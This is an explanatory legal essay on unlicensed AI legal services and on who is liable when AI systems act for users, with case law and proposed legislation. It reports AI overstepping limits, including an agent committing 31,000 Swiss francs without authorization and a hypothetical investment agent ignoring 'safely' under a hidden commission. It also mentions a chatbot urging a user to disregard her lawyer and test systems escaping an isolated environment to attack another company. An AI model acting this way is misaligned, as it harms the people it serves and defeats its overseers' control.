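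Ruth could apply for a patent on her own invention without a practitioner, and she could have an AI system write the application. But the patent office requires people to enter their own signatures on filings. It explained in 2024 guidance that AI systems cannot sign documents or hold the accounts people use to file them. Whoever signs also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, and assuming that the software is accurate does not count as one.

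The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separates preparing a tax return from representing the taxpayer. Software can fill in Ruth's return, and she signs it under penalty of perjury. If the IRS audits her, she can speak for herself or use the agency's power of attorney form to appoint a representative. The representative must be an eligible individual, usually a lawyer, an accountant or an "enrolled agent," a tax specialist whom the IRS has admitted to practice. Some close relatives also qualify, but nephews do not. The representative must also sign the form, declaring under penalty of perjury that they are eligible. Ruth can use a different form to let a company see her tax records, but not argue for her.

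Tax software also shows how selectively states enforce their licensing laws. It applies the law to a customer's facts and produces a legal document. The Utah working group thinks this would count as unauthorized practice of law in some places, but nobody proposes to ban the software.

### Access to justice and state experiments

The case for relaxing the rules is that most people in Ruth's position would otherwise get no help. At $300 an hour, 40 hours of a lawyer's work on the builder's claim would cost $12,000, two-thirds of the amount in dispute. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, argues in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* that most low- and middle-income Americans cannot get affordable legal help, and that vague licensing rules discourage people from building tools for them. The Utah group cites research finding that lawyers report unlicensed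 practice more often than consumers do, which suggests that some enforcement protects lawyers' business.

But bad advice can be worse than none. Dela Torre's lawyer gave her an unwelcome answer that was apparently right, and ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her to ignore it. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer for the original dispute probably cannot afford to sue a software company afterwards. What users tell the software may not be confidential either. Rakoff refused to protect Heppner's conversations with Claude, although a New York court has since let a man representing himself claim protection for the work he did with AI.

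Utah has the longest experience with loosening these rules. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a "sandbox," a program in which approved businesses can offer legal services that would otherwise break the rules on licensing or on who may own a law firm. The court planned a two-year trial but later extended it to seven years, so it ends in 2027 (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, 2025).

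Utah's sandbox produced no AI service that operated without lawyers. One business won approval for a service with little or no lawyer involvement, but never launched it and later withdrew. Three others offered software with some lawyer involvement, for work such as reviewing contracts and clearing criminal records. The working group says the sandbox opened before the technology was ready. By the time AI systems could handle complex legal tasks, consumers were using them directly, and the providers had not asked Utah for permission. Consumer complaints were rare, but this is weak evidence of safety because so few businesses took part and there are no comparable figures for ordinary lawyers.

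The group's draft of August 2026 would take a simpler approach, exempting software from the licensing rule if the provider clearly warns users that the tool is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes and that their conversations are not privileged. Utah had not adopted the draft when the group met in September. The draft's wording, "providing legal services through technology-based tools," could arguably cover speaking at a hearing, but judges would still control who appears before them.

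Texas passed its similar exemption in 1999, after a federal judge had banned a program called *Quicken Family Lawyer*, though the draft treats the exemption as recent. The Texas statute excludes software from the practice of law if it clearly states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. However, such a warning is easy to add and easy to ignore. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the boundary should depend on what a system is built to do and to refuse, not on disclaimers. A system could, for example, explain what a settlement is but decline to draft a motion attacking one. That restriction would have benefited Nippon Life, but it would also deny help to people with good grounds for such a motion.

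Colorado's compromise is a three-year policy of not prosecuting providers that disclose that they are not lawyers, explain their privacy practices, take reasonable steps to reduce errors and avoid acting as anyone's representative. The policy would therefore cover a system that drafts Ruth's answer but not one that speaks for her. It excludes cases about custody, safety or imprisonment, where a mistake could do the most harm. The policy limits what the regulator does, but it would not necessarily stop a private lawsuit like Nippon Life's.

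New York legislators, by contrast, have considered a bill that would restrict chatbots from giving professional advice and let users sue. According to the Utah group's minutes, the bill could shut down two tools for tenants, one about housing conditions and one for recovering security deposits.

Japan's government plans to stop bans on unlicensed legal and tax accounting work from blocking AI services (정 (2026), in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진*). An expert panel began discussing in November how much licensed work AI may do, and the government wants the basic principles by the end of 2026 (日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026)).

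The Utah group expects that providers of fully autonomous legal services may eventually ask for their own licenses. Utah's ban on AI personhood would make it hard to license the software itself, but the state could license the company that runs it, as England did with Garfield. Utah would then have to decide whether to require named human lawyers as well.

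## Who is liable when software fills a representative role

Garfield's clients can complain to a regulated firm if its software claims the wrong amount. Most people who let an AI system act for them have no such firm to complain to, so after a loss they have to work out whom to sue.

Suppose Clara holds a durable power of attorney for her 81-year-old father, Henry, who has dementia. She pays $20 a month for a general-purpose AI system, connects it to his brokerage account and writes, "Invest Dad's $200,000 safely. He may need a care home in two years." The system puts $150,000 into high-yield notes, which are loans to a property developer. The developer pays the system's provider 3% of every sale, which comes to $4,500 here. Nobody tells Clara about this payment. Within a year the notes lose 40% of their value, and Henry loses $60,000.

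### The possible defendants

Henry cannot sue the system itself, which leaves Clara and three companies.

| Defendant | Claim | What Henry's side must prove | What may block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Breach of her duties under the power of attorney | She was careless in choosing, limiting or watching the system, and this caused the loss | A clause excusing honest mistakes, or her lack of money |
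| Provider | Disloyalty | It was Henry's fiduciary and took a secret commission | Terms under which it only licenses software |
| Provider | Negligence or a defective product | Careless design or a defect caused the loss | Limits on claims for purely financial loss |
| Provider | Fraud or negligent misrepresentation | Clara relied on something false or wrongly concealed | The system may have told her nothing, and no human may have meant to deceive her |
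| Provider | Breach of contract | The system did not do what the provider promised | Disclaimers and a cap on damages |
| Developer that issued the notes | Misleading investors | Its sales documents misstated or omitted something important | The documents may be accurate, or the company may be bankrupt |
| Brokerage firm | Carelessness in carrying out the trades | It had a duty to question the orders | It recommended nothing and followed apparently valid instructions |

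Clara is the easiest to hold liable, because she certainly owed Henry a duty of care. A careful person would probably have noticed that three-quarters of his savings were in one company's debt, or set a limit beforehand. If a court agrees, and a government bond fund would have earned 4% on the $150,000, she owes $66,000 for the loss and the missed earnings.

It is less clear who would bring the case. Henry can't, and the power of attorney may well put Clara in charge of his lawsuits. Another relative would have to ask a court to review her conduct or to appoint a conservator who could sue her. Clara may not have $66,000, and even if she does, the provider keeps its commission unless someone recovers it.

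Clara has a better reason to sue the provider, and she could do so on Henry's behalf. Her best argument is that the provider was itself a fiduciary, either because it agreed to act for Henry or because it gave investment advice for pay. The commission might also make it a broker, since brokers typically earn a percentage of sales. Brokers generally have to register with the SEC, and the rules could help Clara cancel her contract if the provider had not registered. But canceling a $20 subscription would not recover the $60,000.

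If the provider was not a fiduciary, its silence about the commission is harder to challenge as fraud, because companies dealing with customers at arm's length usually have no general duty to disclose what they earn. State consumer protection laws may still treat the silence as deceptive, but some do not cover securities.

The claim against the developer has the same problem. A company that secretly pays an adviser can be liable for helping the adviser betray a client, but the developer can't have helped the provider betray Henry if the provider owed him no loyalty.

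### Five gaps

If Clara had instead hired Tom, a human adviser at an investment firm, and he had bought the same notes for the same secret commission, Henry could sue Tom for disloyalty and the firm for what Tom did in the course of his job. Neither claim would require Henry to show why Tom preferred the notes. With software in Tom's place, Henry faces five gaps.

One is the missing fiduciary. Tom owed Henry loyalty, the software cannot, and the provider may never have agreed to.

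Another problem is that software cannot commit a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud). Employers are liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, and Baker McKenzie lists this rule among those that could make companies responsible for their AI systems. But the rule traditionally requires an employee who did something wrong. Clara's lawyer would have to show that a person at the provider committed a tort or that the company itself was careless.

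*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares a system that drifts from its instructions to an employee on a "frolic," the legal term for going off on one's own business. Employers are ordinarily not liable for a frolic, so the comparison could excuse the person the system acts for. Yao pairs the comparison with strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

That claim faces an obstacle because Henry's loss is purely financial. Product liability developed for exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and it covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, partly because one error could otherwise expose a company to claims from everyone who lost money. If a faulty update had made Clara's phone overheat and burn Henry's sofa, he would have a stronger product liability claim for the sofa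 than for his savings. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product.

Contract law won't help Clara much if the provider wrote its terms carefully. The terms will probably describe the service as information rather than financial advice, guarantee no results, require arbitration, and limit damages to the fees she paid in the past year, which were $240. Courts may refuse to enforce that limit in cases of fraud and, in many states, gross negligence, but she would have to prove one or the other.

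If Clara signed up as Henry's agent, the contract is his and its terms bind him, including its limits. If she signed up in her own name, the terms may not restrict his tort claims, but he may also have no contract to sue on.

The last gap is the difficulty of proving why the system acted. Clara can read its explanation, perhaps that the notes offered "attractive income with limited volatility," but a model's explanation can leave out what influenced it. An expert could give the system her instruction 100 times with the provider's commission settings and 100 times without them. If it bought the notes in 60 of the runs with the settings and 4 of the runs without them, a judge would have good evidence that the commission settings influenced the purchase. But only the provider has the settings, and it may have retired the model. The expert's bill could also use up much of what Henry recovered.

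Yao wants courts to treat the log of the exchange between user and system as the main evidence and use it to identify where the system departed from what the user had authorized. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI system to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorized it to seek access, but not to spend that much.

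Clara's log would similarly show the word "safely," the purchase of the notes and no request for her approval. This is useful evidence that the system ignored her instruction, but it would not show whether the commission was the reason. Yao would also require providers to build systems that check a user's limits, disclose uncertainty and keep adequate logs. A system built to this standard might have asked Clara before spending $150,000.

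### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case on a company's liability for its chatbot was a dispute with Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel.

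In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission." It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

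The tribunal awarded $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (Two slips in its arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

*Moffatt* deals with three of the gaps. The tribunal did not look for an employee at fault, allowed recovery of a purely financial loss, and did not require proof of why the chatbot got the policy wrong. Air Canada had given no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development because earlier law had focused on preprogrammed tools.

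The *Moffatt* decision has limited authority. Hedley's message to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also lost its contractual defense only because it failed to give the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms, a mistake that a provider with a good lawyer would not make.

Clara could bring a similar claim if the system had told her that the notes were safe. American law can make someone pay for carelessly giving false information to guide another person's business decisions, and the provider's 3% gave it a financial interest in Clara's. But if the system bought the notes without describing them, she had no statement to rely on, which is why misrepresentation law suits chatbots that give advice better than systems that act.

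### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through software from Workday. Every company rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. The plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring function to Workday, whose tools rejected some applicants and recommended others. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birthday before excluding those over 40. The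 spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

The possible agent is therefore the company that provides the software. When Lin wrote that the statutes draw no distinction between delegating to "an automated agent" and to a live human, she was explaining why Workday could not escape liability by using software to do the work, and she did not hold that software can owe duties.

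Lin was also worried about a liability gap. At the hearing she asked about a provider that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the provider were only a seller of software, seemingly nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed, and his case proceeds on the theory that Workday's tools had a disproportionate effect.

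Control is the difficult element, because employers cannot inspect Workday's ranking rules, and Lin herself reasoned that suing Workday would not be redundant because its customers lack tight control over it. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that under the Restatement only the right to control matters. An employer can overrule a recommendation, turn off a feature or end the contract. This is a fair reading of the Restatement, but customers have similar rights against many suppliers. The function that the customer has handed over better distinguishes Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet.

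In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, according to Chang. In March 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the age claims but dismissed claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law (MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026)).

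The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and on June 22 Lin let the California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday, as an agent under California law, is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers are liable.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action. On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and reject the plaintiffs' proposed wider class actions. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge," and argues that a court could judge agency only job by job, because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The hearing is on March 9, 2027 (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated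 against anyone.

If a judge applied Lin's reasoning to Henry's savings, the provider would have been doing Tom's job through software, and could be the missing fiduciary. If the provider were directly liable, Clara would not need to find a guilty employee. But Lin was applying a discrimination statute that contains the words "any agent," and courts read discrimination laws broadly because of their purpose. Clara has no such statute, so she would have to prove ordinary agency, including that the provider consented to act for Henry. Lin's reasoning also would not remove the limits in her contract.

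### California's bar on blaming the software

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). If Henry's case were in California, neither the provider nor Clara could defend against his claim by arguing that the system had picked the notes by itself.

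The argument was already weak because courts treat software as a tool. The statute mainly stops companies from reviving it in more sophisticated forms as AI systems become more independent. An article on Mondaq describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted." The statute does not create a new claim, so Henry would still need to prove a duty, a breach and a resulting loss.

Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity." Software is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so a jury could divide the blame between Clara and the provider but could not assign any to the system. That makes it harder to shift blame onto the system, but it would not close any of Henry's five gaps.

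The exception for foreseeability could weaken the bar, because a provider that cannot blame the system's autonomy may instead make the nearly identical argument that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Yao discusses the reply that courts should ask only whether this general kind of failure was foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted the exact purchase in Henry's account, but a company that earns 3% on sales of a risky product could easily foresee that its system might sell too much of it. Yao points out that this may establish the provider's duty without settling how much of the blame belongs to Clara.

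### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has changed product liability more than any American state has. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Member countries must write its rules into their own laws. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a provider's servers, but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

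An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company can then rebut the presumption. A company cannot exclude its liability by contract. For covered losses, these rules deal well with the problems of proof and disclaimers, and do not require an employee to have been at fault.

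The directive would not cover Henry's loss even if he lived in Europe. It compensates people for death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data that they do not use professionally. It excludes purely financial loss, as well as discrimination and invasions of privacy that cause no other covered damage, so it would not help Mobley either. If the system had deleted Henry's family photographs, he could claim the cost of restoring them, but he would need some other law to recover the $60,000.

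A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped a little. In fault-based claims, it would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did or failed to do. It could have covered financial losses wherever national law did, because it was not limited to injuries and property damage. French negligence law generally covers such losses, while German law mostly does not.

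Even so, the proposal would have helped Henry less than its name suggests. Its rules on disclosing evidence applied only to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for scoring borrowers but not ordinary software for picking investments. He would also have had to prove fault first. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

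### Senator Warner's bill

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), or the AI AGENT Act. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that systems it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident Warner cited when he presented the bill (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)).

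According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require covered AI systems to have the user's documented, revocable authorization, limited in scope, and to keep records of their actions. Clara would then have a record of what she had allowed and what the system did. That would give her some of the evidence she lacks, although the record might not show that the commission influenced the system's actions.

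Much of the bill concerns competition. Warner's June draft covered online platforms with more than 50 million American users a month in fields including shopping and personal finance. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that these platforms would have to let users' chosen AI systems manage accounts and transactions on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A store as large as Amazon could no longer simply refuse such systems.

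*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) shows that the June draft calls the software a "custodial user agent" and defines its provider separately. Calling the software an agent would not by itself make it a fiduciary or give Henry a claim for his loss. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

### Objective standards

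In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. AI systems have no intentions, at least in the sense these rules require, so a company could escape some kinds of liability by giving a human's work to software.

Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Negligence law and much of contract law already use such standards. Courts could either treat a program as intending the foreseeable results of its actions or, more importantly, hold the people and companies behind it to a suitable standard of care. Ayres and Balkin use "agents" loosely. They place liability on humans and companies, and argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using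 a program in place of a human.

A court would ask whether a reasonable adviser would have put 75% of Henry's savings into one developer's notes when Henry was 81 and might need the money in two years. A reasonable adviser obviously would not have. Nobody would have to establish what the system was "trying" to do, so the standard would help with proof as well as with the lack of a wrongdoer.

A provider could object that it sold a general-purpose tool for $20 a month and never offered the care of a professional. This is the main weakness in applying the idea to Henry. An objective standard determines how carefully someone must act once they have a duty, but the provider may deny that it has a duty. The standard would not by itself overcome the limits on recovering financial loss or the terms that Clara accepted.

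It works best with a duty of loyalty, which is already largely objective. If the provider owed Henry that duty, Clara could recover the $4,500 without showing that the money had affected the system's choice. She would still have to connect the breach to the $60,000.

### Do torts need an overhaul?

Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks modest changes to tort law are enough. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, he criticizes "technological exceptionalism," the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and argues that AI creates distinctive liability problems only when systems are complex or benefit third parties.

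Herbosch proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a product has such a defect when it departs from its intended design, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If the system recommended the notes because a batch of advertisements had slipped into its financial training data, Henry's lawyer would not have to show that an engineer was careless. When the flaw comes from a deliberate choice of data, though, the product matches its design, and a design defect claim would fit better.

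Herbosch also compares the difficulty of proving causation to that in medical malpractice cases. A patient who gets worse after surgery often cannot show exactly what went wrong, so courts rely on experts, probabilities and sometimes presumptions. Comparing how often a system buys the notes with and without a commission would provide similar evidence. This approach makes causation easier to prove, and strict liability for bad data removes the need to find a wrongdoer.

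Herbosch is persuasive about physical harm. If an AI system in a hospital pump gives a patient the wrong dose, product liability law already has most of the necessary rules. Henry's loss is a harder case, but mostly for reasons that predate AI. If Clara had followed a conventional program that miscalculated the notes' risk, she would have faced the same limits on recovering financial loss and the same $240 cap.

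People now use software for work they used to give to someone like Tom, whose duty of loyalty avoided most of those limits. A legislature could restore much of that protection with a fairly short rule: a company whose AI system invests for a customer owes that customer an adviser's duties, and its terms of service cannot waive them. Henry's lawyer could then sue a fiduciary for a financial loss and ignore the cap. Proving that the commission caused the loss would still be difficult, unless the rule also required the provider to show that the system would have bought the notes without the commission.
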